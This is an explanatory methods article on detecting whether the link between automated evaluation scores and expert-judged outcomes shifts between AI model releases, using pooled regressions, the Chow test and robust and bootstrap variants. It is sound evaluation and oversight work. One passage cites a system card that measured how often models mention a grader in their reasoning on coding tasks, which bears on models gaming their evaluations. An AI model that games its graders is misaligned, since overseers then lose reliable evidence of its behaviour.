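# Testing whether the relation between evaluation scores and outcomes has changed across AI model releases, using pooled samples

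## Scores, outcomes and samples from several releases

Developers and outside evaluators judge AI models largely by cheap automatic measurements, such as a second model's rating of how harmful an answer is, or whether a piece of code passes a test suite. These measurements are useful because they indicate outcomes that are slower and more expensive to observe, such as an expert's verdict on the answer or a maintainer's decision to accept the code. The relation between score and outcome can change when the developer updates the model, so that the same score goes with different outcomes before and after the update. Economists have a standard method for detecting such changes in survey data, which is to pool samples from different years and test whether one relation fits them all. The method also works for model releases, though the way evaluators choose prompts and graders creates additional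 problems.

A *release* is one fixed version of a model that a developer makes available. Suppose a developer makes release A of a chatbot available and, some months later, release B. For each release, an automated grader rates the answers to a batch of red-team prompts (requests that testers write to draw out harmful help) from 0, harmless, to 10, extremely harmful. This rating is the *score*, S. Experts then label 200 randomly chosen answers from each release as harmful or not. This label is the *outcome*, Y, which equals 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, so the average of Y is the share of harmful answers. The *score-to-outcome relation*, E[Y | S], is the average outcome at each value of the score within one release. At S = 5, it is the share of answers rated 5 that experts call harmful.

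*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a real tool much like this. It generates test conversations for a chosen behaviour, and a judge model scores each one from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main figure reported is the share of conversations scoring 7 or more. To check the judge, the team labelled 40 conversations by hand, and the best of 11 judge models reached a rank correlation of 0.86 with those labels. The 40 labels cover 12 behaviours, or three or four labels per behaviour, which may be enough to choose between judges but is far too few to estimate the relation for one release, let alone compare two.

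### Three questions about an update

Someone who asks whether release B "got worse" may be asking whether the scores, the outcomes, or the relation between them changed. The scores changed if the grader's ratings run higher or lower than they did for release A. The outcomes changed if experts find a larger or smaller share of answers harmful. The relation changed if an answer rated 5 is more or less likely to be harmful than an answer rated 5 was under release A.

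One identity ties the three together. Within any release,

E[Y] = Σ P(S = s) × E[Y | S = s], summing over all scores s.

In words, the overall share of harmful answers is the average of the relation, weighted by how often each score occurs. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the grader only ever gives ratings of 1, 5 and 9. Under release A, half the answers get a 1, a quarter get a 5 and a quarter get a 9, and experts find 10%, 30% and 50% of these groups harmful. The overall share is then 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.25. Here are four things that release B might do:

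| | Answers rated 1 / 5 / 9 | Mean score | Harmful at 1 / 5 / 9 | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 50 / 25 / 25% | 4 | 10 / 30 / 50% | 25% |
| B: higher scores, same relation | 25 / 25 / 50% | 6 | 10 / 30 / 50% | 35% |
| B: same scores, steeper relation | 50 / 25 / 25% | 4 | 10 / 50 / 90% | 40% |
| B: higher scores, flatter relation | 25 / 25 / 50% | 6 | 10 / 22 / 34% | 25% |
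| B: same scores, flat relation | 50 / 25 / 25% | 4 | 25 / 25 / 25% | 25% |

With the same scores and a steeper relation, a team that watches only the grader would miss a rise in harmful answers from 25% to 40%. With higher scores and a flatter relation, the team would raise an alarm over a release that does no more harm than its predecessor. This could happen if release B's answers were only more lurid in style. The flat relation is the worst case, because the score no longer predicts harm, but the mean score and the harmful share are both unchanged, so comparing averages cannot reveal the problem.

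The identity also splits any change in outcomes into two parts. Write m(s) for the relation and P(s) for the share of answers at each score, with subscripts for the release:

E_B[Y] − E_A[Y] = Σ [P_B(s) − P_A(s)] × m_A(s) + Σ P_B(s) × [m_B(s) − m_A(s)].

The left-hand sum is the change in outcomes expected from the new scores if the old relation still held, and the right-hand sum is the change due to the new relation. For the release with higher scores and a flatter relation, the two sums are +10 and −10 percentage points, so the total change is zero.

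Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, build a check on the right-hand sum. They fit a calibration, a rule that turns judge scores into expected outcomes, on answers from one system. They then apply it to another system and average the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes. On 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the rule carried over to three of the four other systems they tried. It failed on the fourth, which they had deliberately made unhelpful and whose outcomes averaged 0.31 below the predictions. GPT-5 supplied the verdicts in place of the expert, so the experiment shows one model's scores diverging from another model's judgement. This limitation doesn't affect the main finding that the relation can change even when the prompts stay the same, because a different system writes different kinds of answers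 and the judge's biases interact with them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) supports the same conclusion with human labels, since the accuracy of its harmfulness judges depended on which model had written the answer. However, it used four models of different families and sizes rather than successive releases of one model, whose answers are probably more similar.

Some of the best data on successive releases comes from the evaluation organisation METR (2026) and concerns code. Five models attempted the same 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades patches by running tests. Four maintainers of the projects concerned reviewed the patches that passed and said whether they would merge them. The score here is a test pass and the outcome is a maintainer's decision to merge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 30 passing patches, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 63. Across the five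 models, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had merged.

METR also found some sign that merge rates were rising more slowly than pass rates. This could happen even if the relation between them hadn't changed. In its main analysis METR counted every failing patch as a rejection, so the merge rate is the pass rate times the share of passing patches that maintainers accept. If that share were one half for every model, going from 30 passes to 63 would raise merges from 15 to about 32, and the gap between passes and merges would also roughly double. The relevant number is the merge rate among passing patches, which METR reports separately for each model. With 30 patches, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 18 percentage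 points either way.

### New prompts or the same prompts again

Evaluators can collect the data for such a comparison by drawing a new batch of prompts for each release and stacking the results, marking each row with its release. Alternatively, they can run the same batch of prompts on every release.

The stacked dataset is a *pooled sample*. *Pooling Cross Sections across Time*, a textbook chapter by Wooldridge, defines the survey version, the independently pooled cross section, as random samples drawn from a large population at different points in time. His wage data contain 550 people from 1978 and 534 different people from 1985. Because the samples are drawn independently, one row's error is unrelated to another's, and ordinary regression formulas apply with little adjustment. The population may still differ between the two years, so Wooldridge lets the intercept, and sometimes the slopes,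 vary by year.

Running the same prompts again is *repeated measurement*, and econometricians call the resulting data panel data. METR's comparison uses this method, as does Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* used a single judge to measure how often Mythos 5.1 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 mention a grader in their reasoning on matched coding tasks, and found similar rates. Because the tasks and the judge were fixed, neither can explain a difference in scores. But the comparison doesn't include an outcome, so it can't show whether the relation between scores and outcomes has changed.

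Using the same prompts for both releases removes a lot of noise, since a prompt that is unusually dangerous is dangerous for both. But the rows are then no longer independent, and the analysis has to account for this. Fixed prompts also become less useful over time. Anthropic worries that evaluations leak into the training data of later models, so its tool Bloom writes new scenarios on every run unless the user asks for fixed ones.

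*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three successive Llama releases with human survey data on the same 14 test pairs. The two older releases each agreed with the human data on the sign of the result in 13 pairs, and the newest in only 10. This is a good reason not to assume that a newer release matches or improves on the older one's validity. But with a fixed panel this small, the difference is only three pairs, and the paper treats the exact ranking as no more than indicative.

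Pooling releases has two advantages over fitting each one separately. It provides more data, which matters because expert labels are expensive. If the relation is the same in both releases, 400 labels give a more precise estimate of it than 200. Pooling also allows a direct test of whether the relation changed, with a margin of error for the change itself. The extra data help only if the test finds no change. *Pooled Cross-Sections*, a set of lecture slides from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, shows how a single estimate can mislead when the relation differs between samples. In the 1978 and 1985 wage data, one line fitted to both years puts the return to a year of schooling at 6.9%, while separate lines give 5.2% for 1978 and 7.7% for 1985.

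### Slopes, errors and power

The simplest model of the relation is a straight line. For release A in the table the line is

share harmful = 0.05 + 0.05 × S.

The 0.05 on its own is the *intercept*, the predicted share at a score of zero. The number multiplying S is the *slope*. Each extra point on the grader's scale goes with 5 more harmful answers per hundred. If release B has higher scores and a flatter relation, as in the table, its slope is 0.03.

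The experts label only 200 answers per release, and a different 200 would give a somewhat different line. The *standard error* measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. It is about 0.009 for release A's slope. Pooling both releases would reduce it to roughly 0.006 if they share one slope. The standard error of the difference between two separately estimated slopes is about 0.012, larger than for either slope alone because both estimates contribute noise.

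Now suppose the estimated slopes are exactly 0.05 and 0.03. The *null hypothesis* is that the true slope didn't change. The *p-value*, about 0.10 here, is the probability of an estimated change at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. The usual convention is to reject the null hypothesis only when the p-value is below 0.05, so the team would not declare a change.

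The team should not conclude that the relation held, because the test could easily have missed a change. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size. For a true drop from 0.05 to 0.03, power is only about 37% with 200 labels per release, but about 90% with 800.

METR's data also give strong evidence of a gap between pass rates and merge rates, but weaker evidence that the gap changed over time. After adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency, pass rates exceeded merge rates by an average of 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7, which is too large a gap to plausibly be due to chance. The difference in yearly improvement was 9.6 points, with a standard error of 5.5, which is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. When METR kept only the models that had been state of the art at release, the difference fell to 4.1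 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the data provide very little evidence about the trend.

### What the comparison assumes

Attributing a changed slope to release B requires the prompts for both releases to come from the same distribution. The batches can contain different prompts, but any difference in their mix of topics, attack styles and difficulty must be due to chance.

Treating the pooled sample as one body of evidence, or using release A's calibration on release B, requires the relation between scores and outcomes to be the same across releases. Economists who predict long-term outcomes from early ones call this comparability. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) states it for a business forecasting customers' long-term retention and revenue from their early behaviour: among customers with the same characteristics and early behaviour, long-term results must have the same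 distribution in the historical data as in the new experiment. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) writes it as a conditional independence, G ⊥ Y | S, X, where G is the sample a row comes from, Y the long-term outcome, S the early outcomes and X background characteristics. Once S and X are known, knowing the sample doesn't help predict Y. For averages, it is enough that E[Y | S, X] is the same in both samples.

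Expert labels from both releases allow a direct test of the stability assumption, but they don't ensure that the two batches of prompts are comparable. If the batch for release B contains more chemistry questions, and the grader is poor at chemistry, the slope will flatten even if release B answers every prompt exactly as release A would have.

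## The pooled regression and the Chow test

When experts have labelled outputs from both releases, and the two batches of prompts differ only by chance, a single regression can estimate both lines and the difference between them. Let D be a marker that equals 0 for outputs of release A and 1 for outputs of release B. The model is

Y = a + bS + cD + d(S × D) + error.

For release A, the terms with D are zero, so the line is a + bS. For release B, the line is (a + c) + (b + d)S. Therefore, c is the difference in intercept and d is the difference in slope. The product S × D is called the *interaction term*.

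In the running example, release A's line was 0.05 + 0.05S. The version of release B with higher scores and a flatter relation has the line 0.07 + 0.03S, so c = 0.02 and d = −0.02. The negative d means that each extra point of score goes with a smaller increase in harmful answers, three per hundred in release B compared with five in release A.

The coefficient c is the gap between the lines at S = 0, a rating that the grader in this example never gives, so a positive c does not mean that release B is more harmful at a given score. The gap at score S is c + dS, which is zero at a score of 1, −8 percentage points at 5 and −16 points at 9. Release B's answers are therefore less often harmful at every rating above 1.

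The value of c also depends on where the scale's zero is. If the team subtracts 5 from every score before fitting the model, c becomes −0.08, the gap at a score of 5, while d remains −0.02. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, explains that in general, moving the zero changes neither the interaction coefficient nor its standard error. In its example, a regression predicts reading scores from mathematics scores, social studies scores and the product of the two. The mathematics coefficient is −0.11 on the raw scores and 0.48 when the scores are measured from their averages, but the interaction coefficient is 0.011 in both cases.

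### Choosing what to test

A team that wants to use release A's calibration on release B without adjustment needs the whole line to be the same for both releases, so it should test c = d = 0. If that hypothesis is true, any change in the average outcome is due only to a change in the scores.

A team that only needs an extra point of score to predict the same change in the outcome as before should test d = 0 and let c take any value. If the slopes are equal, the team can keep release A's slope and re-estimate only the intercept for release B, which takes fewer labels than estimating a new line.

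If the team assumes that d = 0, it can drop the interaction term and test c. The gap between the two lines is then the same at every score, so it doesn't matter where the zero is. If the interaction term stays in the model, testing c only checks whether the two lines meet at S = 0.

In the wage data from the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid slides, log wages clearly rose between 1978 and 1985. The marker for 1985 has a coefficient of 0.348 (standard error 0.029) in the model without an interaction term. Adding the interaction between schooling and year changes that coefficient to 0.030 (standard error 0.137). It is now the estimated gap for a worker with no schooling, so a value near zero doesn't mean that wages stayed the same for everyone. For a worker with 12 years of schooling, the interaction coefficient of 0.025 makes the estimated gap 0.030 + 12 × 0.025 = 0.33.

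### The F statistic

Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the *residual sum of squares* (RSS), the sum of the squared differences between actual outcomes and the line's predictions. Suppose the team fits one line to all the outputs, which gives RSS_pooled, and a separate line to each release, which gives RSS_A and RSS_B. RSS_A + RSS_B can't be larger than RSS_pooled, because each separate line could equal the pooled line. It will nearly always be a little smaller, even if the relation hasn't changed, because the separate lines have more coefficients and can fit more of the noise.

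Let k be the number of coefficients in one line, here 2, and let σ² be the variance of the errors. If the true lines are identical, each of the k extra coefficients lowers the RSS by σ² on average. The improvement per extra coefficient, (RSS_pooled − RSS_A − RSS_B)/k, is then an estimate of σ². The scatter around the separate lines gives another estimate, (RSS_A + RSS_B)/(n_A + n_B − 2k), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of labelled outputs. This estimate is valid whether or not the lines are the same. The test statistic is the ratio of the two:

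F = [(RSS_pooled − RSS_A − RSS_B)/k] / [(RSS_A + RSS_B)/(n_A + n_B − 2k)].

A real change in the relation increases the numerator of F but not the denominator. If the relation hasn't changed, F tends to be near 1 and, when the errors are normally distributed with equal variance, follows a known distribution with k and n_A + n_B − 2k *degrees of freedom*, the two divisors in the formula. Software uses this distribution to compute the p-value for the test, which is called the *Chow test*.

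The interaction regression gives the same statistic as the Chow test. For release A's rows, the prediction depends only on a and b. For release B's rows, it depends only on a + c and b + d, and since c and d are free, these sums can take any values regardless of a and b. Minimising the RSS over all four coefficients therefore fits the two lines separately and gives RSS_A + RSS_B. Setting c = d = 0 gives the pooled line. The usual F test of c = d = 0 compares these two fits, so its statistic equals the Chow statistic. *Functional Form, Difference in Differences, and Structural Change*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, derives the statistic this way. In practice the interaction regression is more useful than the formula because it also gives estimates of c and d with their standard errors.

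Now suppose the experts grade how severe the harm in each answer would be, from 0 to 3, and the outcome is the average of several experts' grades. (The yes-or-no outcome of the running example needs some extra care, because its errors can't have equal variance.) The team has 200 graded outputs from each release. The pooled line leaves an RSS of 52, and the separate lines leave 24 and 26. Then

F = [(52 − 24 − 26)/2] / [(24 + 26)/(200 + 200 − 4)] = 1/0.126 = 7.92.

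On 2 and 396 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.0004, so the team can be confident that the lines differ.

The joint test is less sensitive than a test of d alone if only the slope has changed, because it averages the improvement over two coefficients. Suppose the separate lines still had a total residual sum of squares of 50, but the pooled line had 50.6, as did two parallel lines together. The whole improvement of 0.6 would then come from the interaction term. The joint test would give a p-value of about 0.09, and the test of d alone about 0.03. A team that cares only about the slope should therefore choose the test of d, and do so before seeing the data, because running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value raises the false-alarm rate above 5%.

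### The size of the change

An F of 7.92 is strong evidence that the relation changed, but the team can't tell from it how large the change is or at which scores it occurs. Fitting separate lines reduces the unexplained variation only from 52 to 50, or about 4%.

Suppose both releases have the same distribution of scores as release A in the running example, with half the answers rated 1, a quarter rated 5 and a quarter rated 9. The pooled line then runs midway between the separate lines. Each of the 400 predictions moves by half the gap when the team switches to separate lines, and the squares of these movements must add up to 52 − 50 = 2. The average squared gap is therefore 0.02. Many pairs of lines meet this condition, including these two:

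| | Gap at 1 | Gap at 5 | Gap at 9 | c | d | RSS of parallel lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release B shifts up | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 50 |
| Release B tilts | −0.13 | +0.04 | +0.21 | −0.17 | 0.043 | 52 |

The Chow test gives F = 7.92 for both rows. If release B's line shifts up, its answers are slightly worse than release A's at every score. If the line tilts, the average severity at a typical score is unchanged, but the difference in severity between high-scoring and low-scoring answers is larger. Fitting two parallel lines distinguishes these cases, because parallel lines fit as well as separate lines after a shift but no better than the pooled line after a tilt.

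The most useful result to report is probably the gap at the scores that affect decisions, with a margin of error. If the team sends answers rated 9 to a human reviewer, it can subtract 9 from every score and refit the model. The coefficient on D is then the gap at a score of 9. In the tilted case it is 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.34. Margins of error usually grow with distance from the average score. In a wage regression from *Functional Form, Difference in Differences, and Structural Change*, the difference in log wages between women and men is −0.70 at zero years of education (standard error 0.15) and −0.37 at the sample average of 12.8 years (standard error 0.05).

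F also grows with the number of labels. With 20,000 labels per release and the same scatter, an upward shift of 0.014 on the 3-point severity scale would give the same F of 7.92. Few teams would change their plans because of such a small shift.

### A new release with few labels

The Chow test is named after the economist Gregory Chow, who was working on a problem much like an evaluator's. According to Davidson's encyclopedia entry *Chow Test*, Chow had built a model of American demand for cars from data for 1921 to 1953, and he wanted to know whether it could explain new data for 1954 to 1957. Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, put the general question as "whether m additional observations belong to the same regression."

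For a single new observation, the analyst can check whether it falls within a *prediction interval*, the range in which a new point is expected to fall based on the old line. When there are more new observations than coefficients, the analyst can fit a second line and use the F statistic above. Chow's paper treats both as cases of one general method, which also covers new samples that are too small to fit a separate line.

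Evaluators are often in this position soon after a release. Two points always lie exactly on some line, so even the simplest model needs at least three labels from the new release to measure any scatter around the line, and models with more coefficients need more labels. Suppose the team has prompts on eight topics and lets the average severity differ by topic. Each line then has an intercept, a slope and seven topic markers, so k = 9. If the experts have graded only eight answers from release B, one per topic, the team can't estimate a separate line for that release.

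The *predictive* Chow test needs only release A's line. The team fits the model to release A, which gives RSS_A, and then refits it to release A and the m new outputs together, which gives RSS_all. The statistic is

F = [(RSS_all − RSS_A)/m] / [RSS_A/(n_A − k)],

with m and n_A − k degrees of freedom. If the new outputs follow the old relation, each one should add about σ² to the RSS. Suppose that with the topic markers release A's 200 outputs leave an RSS of 23, and that adding the eight new ones raises it to 26. Then F = (3/8)/(23/191) = 3.11, and the p-value is about 0.003. At least some of the eight answers don't fit release A's line.

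Dufour (1980), in *Dummy Variables and Predictive Tests for Structural Change*, shows how to find out which. He adds a marker to the regression for each new observation, equal to 1 for that row and 0 elsewhere. The regression then fits each new row exactly, so the new rows leave no residuals and the coefficients a and b depend on the old data alone. Each marker's coefficient is the old line's prediction error for that observation, and regression software reports its t-statistic. The F test that all the marker coefficients are zero is the predictive Chow test.

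Dufour tried this on an equation that related changes in American national output to changes in the money stock and government spending. He compared 1953–1969 with the 28 quarters from 1970 to 1976, and both versions of the Chow test rejected a stable relation at the 5% level. But only two of those quarters had clearly significant prediction errors, and when he removed them, neither test rejected stability. An evaluator can use the same check to tell whether eight new answers are all somewhat worse than predicted, which would suggest a general shift, or whether one strange answer accounts for the result. With so few answers, someone should also read them.

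Dufour points out that the predictive test responds to a wider range of departures than the comparison of two lines, because any new observation with an unexpected mean can trigger it. He recommends running both tests where the data allow. But the predictive test is weak against a small, uniform shift when m is small. If release B's answers were really 0.14 more severe at every score, a team would detect this about 95% of the time with 200 labels per release, but only about 10% of the time with eight labels. Chow tested his old model on the four new years and concluded that it was still good. With so little new data, his test could probably have caught only a large failure, and the same is true when a team passes a new release on a handful of labels.

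According to Davidson, students in the 1960s found Chow's paper difficult. Fisher (1970), an expository note, made the method accessible by showing that all of Chow's tests are ordinary F tests. Each test compares how well a model fits when some coefficients are fixed at zero with how well it fits when they are estimated freely. The test then became a standard tool and is now built into most statistical software.

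### What the test assumes

The p-value of 0.0004 is accurate only if the model describes reasonably well how the data arose. The most important assumption for evaluators is probably that the relation is a straight line within each release. If the true relation is a curve, and release B's scores fall on a steeper part of it, the test will indicate a change in slope even though the same curve describes both releases.

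The errors must also be independent. If the 200 outputs come from 20 prompts with ten answers each, a prompt that misleads the grader affects the errors in ten rows, and the data contain less information than 200 independent outputs would. Running the same prompts on both releases creates a similar dependence between the two samples.

The F statistic uses a single σ² for both releases, so its p-value can be wrong if outcomes scatter more widely around one release's line than the other's. The exact F distribution also requires normal errors, though non-normality matters little with hundreds of labels per release.

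The analyst must choose where to divide the samples before looking at the outcomes. *Functional Form, Difference in Differences, and Structural Change* splits American petrol consumption at 1973, the year of the oil embargo, and finds F = 67.6 on 6 and 40 degrees of freedom. The embargo was a reason to expect a break at that date, independent of the consumption data. The launch of a new model version is an equally good reason to expect one. If an analyst instead tries many dates and keeps the one with the largest F, the ordinary p-value doesn't apply, because the largest of many F values will often be high by chance.

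### Published uses on AI models

Researchers have used the Chow test on AI models at least twice, though neither study tested expert-labelled outputs from two successive releases. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, used it to compare models with people. They slightly reworded 30 short moral scenarios to change their meaning. In one, a person who cuts off a village elder's beard "to shame him" instead does so "to shave him." Human participants and several models rated how ethical each action was, from −4 to 4. People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48 after the change, while GPT-4o-mini's rating rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

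Schröder and colleagues then predicted the ratings of the reworded scenarios from the ratings of the originals. If a model responds to changes in meaning as people do, one line should fit both the model's ratings and people's. For Llama 3.1, separate lines fitted better (F = 5.47, p = 0.007). They also fitted better for CENTAUR, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on responses from psychology experiments (F = 6.36, p = 0.003).

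The paper also compared correlations between original and reworded ratings, with less decisive results. The correlation was 0.54 for people, 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for CENTAUR, and neither model differed significantly from people after a correction for multiple tests. The F tests had no such correction, which is part of the reason their results were more decisive, but doubling their p-values to allow for two tests would still leave both below 0.05. Another reason is that a correlation describes how closely each group's points follow that group's own line, so two groups can have similar correlations and quite different lines. An evaluator who checks only a grader's correlation at each release could therefore miss a change in the relation.

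People and models rated the same 30 scenarios, so the errors were probably not independent between the groups. An odd rewording that pushed both sets of ratings in the same direction would tend to make the test too conservative, so this dependence is unlikely to explain the result. The F values don't show whether the difference lies in the intercept or the slope. The paper also tests each model only against people, and not Llama against CENTAUR, the pair that most resembles a model before and after an update.

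*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, applies the Chow test across releases. It covers models from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5 that were at the frontier when released, and tracks a measure it calls the compute multiplier. At every release date with at least three models on each side, it fits separate trend lines before and after the date and computes the Chow F statistic against a single line. It places the break where F is largest, on 11 December 2025.

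*TasteVal* repeats the analysis with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability, in place of the release date, and finds a break at GPT-5.2. This version is closer to testing a score-to-outcome relation, since it relates a general score to a more specific measurement. But each model contributes only one point, so a changed trend among models can't show whether a given score means something different for the outputs of one release than for those of the next. The ordinary F tables also don't apply to the scan's largest F, because the scan chose the break from the same data. Uncertainty about the break date makes the estimated trend less certain too. When *TasteVal* treats the date as known, its interval for the doubling time after the break narrows to between 2.3 and 4.8 months.

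## Yes-or-no outcomes and unequal noise

The classical F test uses a single error variance for all outputs, but the variance of yes-or-no labels usually changes with the score. If a share p of the answers at some score is harmful, the variance of the label at that score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the answers are harmful but only about 0.01 when 1% are. Statisticians call this unequal noise *heteroskedasticity*.

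If the relation is the same in two releases, answers with the same score are equally noisy in both. The average noise can still differ, because one release may have more answers at scores where about half of answers are harmful, which is where noise is greatest. A team that tests only the slope also allows the overall level of harm to differ between releases, so the noise can differ even at the same score.

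### How unequal noise distorts the test

Suppose first that each release has its own error variance, σ_A² or σ_B², which is the same at every score, and that the spread of scores is the same in both. The variance of the difference between the two estimated slopes is then proportional to σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B, so a small, noisy sample dominates it. The classical formula replaces both variances with a pooled average, in which the larger sample counts most. The true variance divided by the one that the formula assumes is

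(n_B σ_A² + n_A σ_B²) / (n_A σ_A² + n_B σ_B²).

With equal samples the ratio is 1. Suppose the team has 400 labels from release A, where about 2% of answers are harmful, and 50 from release B, where about 28% are. The error variances are roughly 0.02 and 0.20, and the ratio is 4.5. A test of the slopes at the 5% level would then raise a false alarm about 36% of the time. If the two error variances were swapped, the ratio would be 0.22, and the test would almost never raise a false alarm but would miss many real changes.

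Economists have known about this problem since the 1970s. As Tansel (1987), in *Testing for Structural Change under Heteroscedasticity*, recounts, Toyoda in 1974 and Schmidt and Sickles in 1977 found that the Chow test's false-alarm rate rises only somewhat above its nominal level when the samples are equal, but can be far too high or far too low when they are not. Szczepanik and Domagała (2014), in *A Comparison of Several Tests for Equality of Coefficients*, give precise figures. They simulated a million datasets per setting from two identical quadratic curves with normal errors, and counted how often a 5% Chow test rejected:

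| Sample sizes | First sample has a tenth of the variance | Equal variance | First sample has ten times the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 5.4% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| 30 and 50 | 1.1% | 5.0% | 16.8% |
| 10 and 50 | 0.01% | 5.0% | 54.9% |

A tenfold difference in variance is large for yes-or-no outcomes, but it does occur. The variance differs by about that much between a release with 2.5% harmful answers and one with 50%.

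Adding labels from the old release doesn't solve the problem. Yazıcı, Gökpınar and colleagues (2021) report in *A computational approach test for comparing two linear regression models* that Toyoda concluded the Chow test behaves well if at least one sample is very large, but their own simulations suggest otherwise. In these simulations, the noisier sample had five rows and 16 times the variance of the quieter one, and each line had two coefficients. As the quieter sample grew from 10 rows to 25, the false alarm rate rose from 26% to 54%. This happens because the ratio in the formula above approaches σ_B²/σ_A² rather than 1 as n_A grows.

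A very large F can still be convincing. Giles and Lieberman (1991), in *Bounds on the Effect of Heteroscedasticity on the Chow Test*, calculated upper bounds on the 5% critical value that hold for any values of the explanatory variable. For two coefficients, 40 rows per sample and a tenfold difference in variance, the bound is 6.1, compared with the usual critical value of 3.1. With 40 rows in one sample and 10 in the other, the bound is 16.4.

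These results all assume constant noise within each sample, but the noise in yes-or-no outcomes varies with the score. This can make the test unreliable even when the samples are equal. Suppose that in both releases 90% of answers get a rating of 1, 5% get a 5 and 5% get a 9, and that 1%, 21% and 41% of the answers in these groups are harmful. The answers rated 9 largely determine the slope because they lie furthest from the average score, and their error variance is about eight times the average. The true standard error of the slope is therefore 2.7 times what the classical formula gives. Even with large samples, the classical test of equal slopes would reject about 46% of the time, although the releases are identical.

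*Another Look at Chow's Test* (2004) found in simulations that the test behaves well when the samples are equal in size and both have the same, moderate form of heteroskedasticity. Red-team data in which nearly all answers are harmless probably don't meet these conditions.

### Robust standard errors and the Wald test

The usual fix is to keep the interaction regression and change only the standard errors. A least-squares regression with a yes-or-no outcome is called a *linear probability model* because its predictions are read as probabilities. Its coefficients are easy to interpret as percentage-point changes, but some predictions may fall below 0 or above 1.

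This example uses the earlier version of release B, with higher scores and a flatter relation, and assumes that the 200 labels from each release match the true shares exactly. In release A, experts label as harmful 10 of the 100 answers rated 1, 15 of the 50 rated 5, and 25 of the 50 rated 9. In release B, the counts for the same ratings are 5 of 50, 11 of 50 and 34 of 100. Least squares then gives the same two lines as before, with c = 0.02 and d = −0.02.

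The next step is to estimate the noise separately for each row. MacKinnon (2011), in *Thirty Years of Heteroskedasticity-Robust Inference*, credits White (1980) with showing that this works even though one squared residual is a very poor estimate of one row's variance. The standard error needs only a weighted average of the variances, and the errors in the individual estimates tend to cancel. For one release's slope, the *robust* variance is

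Σ (S_i − S̄)² e_i² / [Σ (S_i − S̄)²]²,

where e_i is the residual of row i and S̄ is the average score. Adding the variances for the two releases gives the robust variance of d. In the example, the standard error of d and its p-value of 0.10 are almost unchanged from before, because the noise is similar in both releases and doesn't vary much with the score.

To test c and d together, the team computes the *Wald statistic*,

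W = (ĉ, d̂) V⁻¹ (ĉ, d̂)ᵀ,

where V is the robust covariance matrix of the two estimates. This is the squared distance of the estimates from zero, measured in standard errors and adjusted for the correlation between them. If the relation hasn't changed and the samples are large, W follows a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. Here W = 4.40 and the p-value is 0.11.

MacKinnon (1988), in *Heteroskedasticity-robust tests for structural change*, calls it "remarkably easy" to make a Chow-type test robust in this way, and in most statistical packages it now takes only one extra option. However, Giles and Lieberman called the finite-sample performance of these robust tests "rather mixed."

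### Small samples and the bootstrap

Robust Wald tests reject too often in small samples, partly because least squares pulls the fitted line towards the data, making residuals smaller on average than the true errors. The effect is strongest for rows with high *leverage*, which are rows that strongly influence the line because their scores are far from the average. In evaluation data, these rows are often the few answers with very high ratings, which may also be the noisiest.

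Software offers several corrections, named HC0 (White's original) through HC4. HC3 divides each residual by one minus its leverage before squaring it, which increases the standard error most where leverage is high. HC3 is a sensible default for small samples, but no correction is best in every case. Stata's *Heteroskedasticity robust standard errors* reports simulations in which the package's basic robust option sometimes gave the most accurate tests for discrete variables, such as a release marker.

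In *Bootstrap Test for a Structural Break under Possible Heteroscedasticity*, Namba (2017) measured how often the Wald test finds a change when there is none. The test statistic used one variance per sample, not one per row. With samples of 10 and 50, an intercept and one slope, and a nominal level of 5%, the false-alarm rate was between 7.5% and 10.6%, and it was 9.3% even when the noise was equal. Yazıcı and colleagues found rates of up to 26% with two coefficients when the smaller sample had only five rows.

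A *bootstrap* test replaces the chi-square distribution with one that the team simulates from its own data. Namba fits a line to each sample, then draws residuals with replacement within each sample and recomputes W, repeating this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated values above the actual W. This brought the false-alarm rate to between 4.2% and 5.4%.

Namba's procedure isn't quite right for yes-or-no outcomes, because it may attach a residual from a low-scoring answer to a high-scoring one, and the residuals of those answers have different variances. The *wild bootstrap* avoids this by keeping each residual with its own row and randomly changing the residual's sign or size. The wild bootstrap was less accurate than the ordinary bootstrap in Namba's simulations, but those simulations had constant noise within each sample, which favours the ordinary bootstrap.

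Yazıcı and colleagues' method adapts more naturally. They fit both samples under the null hypothesis, generate artificial data from that fit, and measure how large W tends to be in those data. Their false-alarm rates stayed between 4.3% and 5.9% in all the settings they tabulated for one or two coefficients. The paper's worked example looks wrong, because it finds no overall difference between two lines (p = 0.57) even though its separate tests show clear differences in both intercept and slope. But the paper's simulated rates for the Chow and Wald tests show the same pattern as those from the other papers.

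For yes-or-no outcomes the steps are:

1. Fit one relation to both releases together, so that each answer has an estimated probability of being harmful. The observed harmful share at each score will do if there are enough answers per score.
2. Keep every answer's score and release, and draw a new label for it with that probability.
3. Fit the interaction regression to the new labels and compute W.
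4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the real one.

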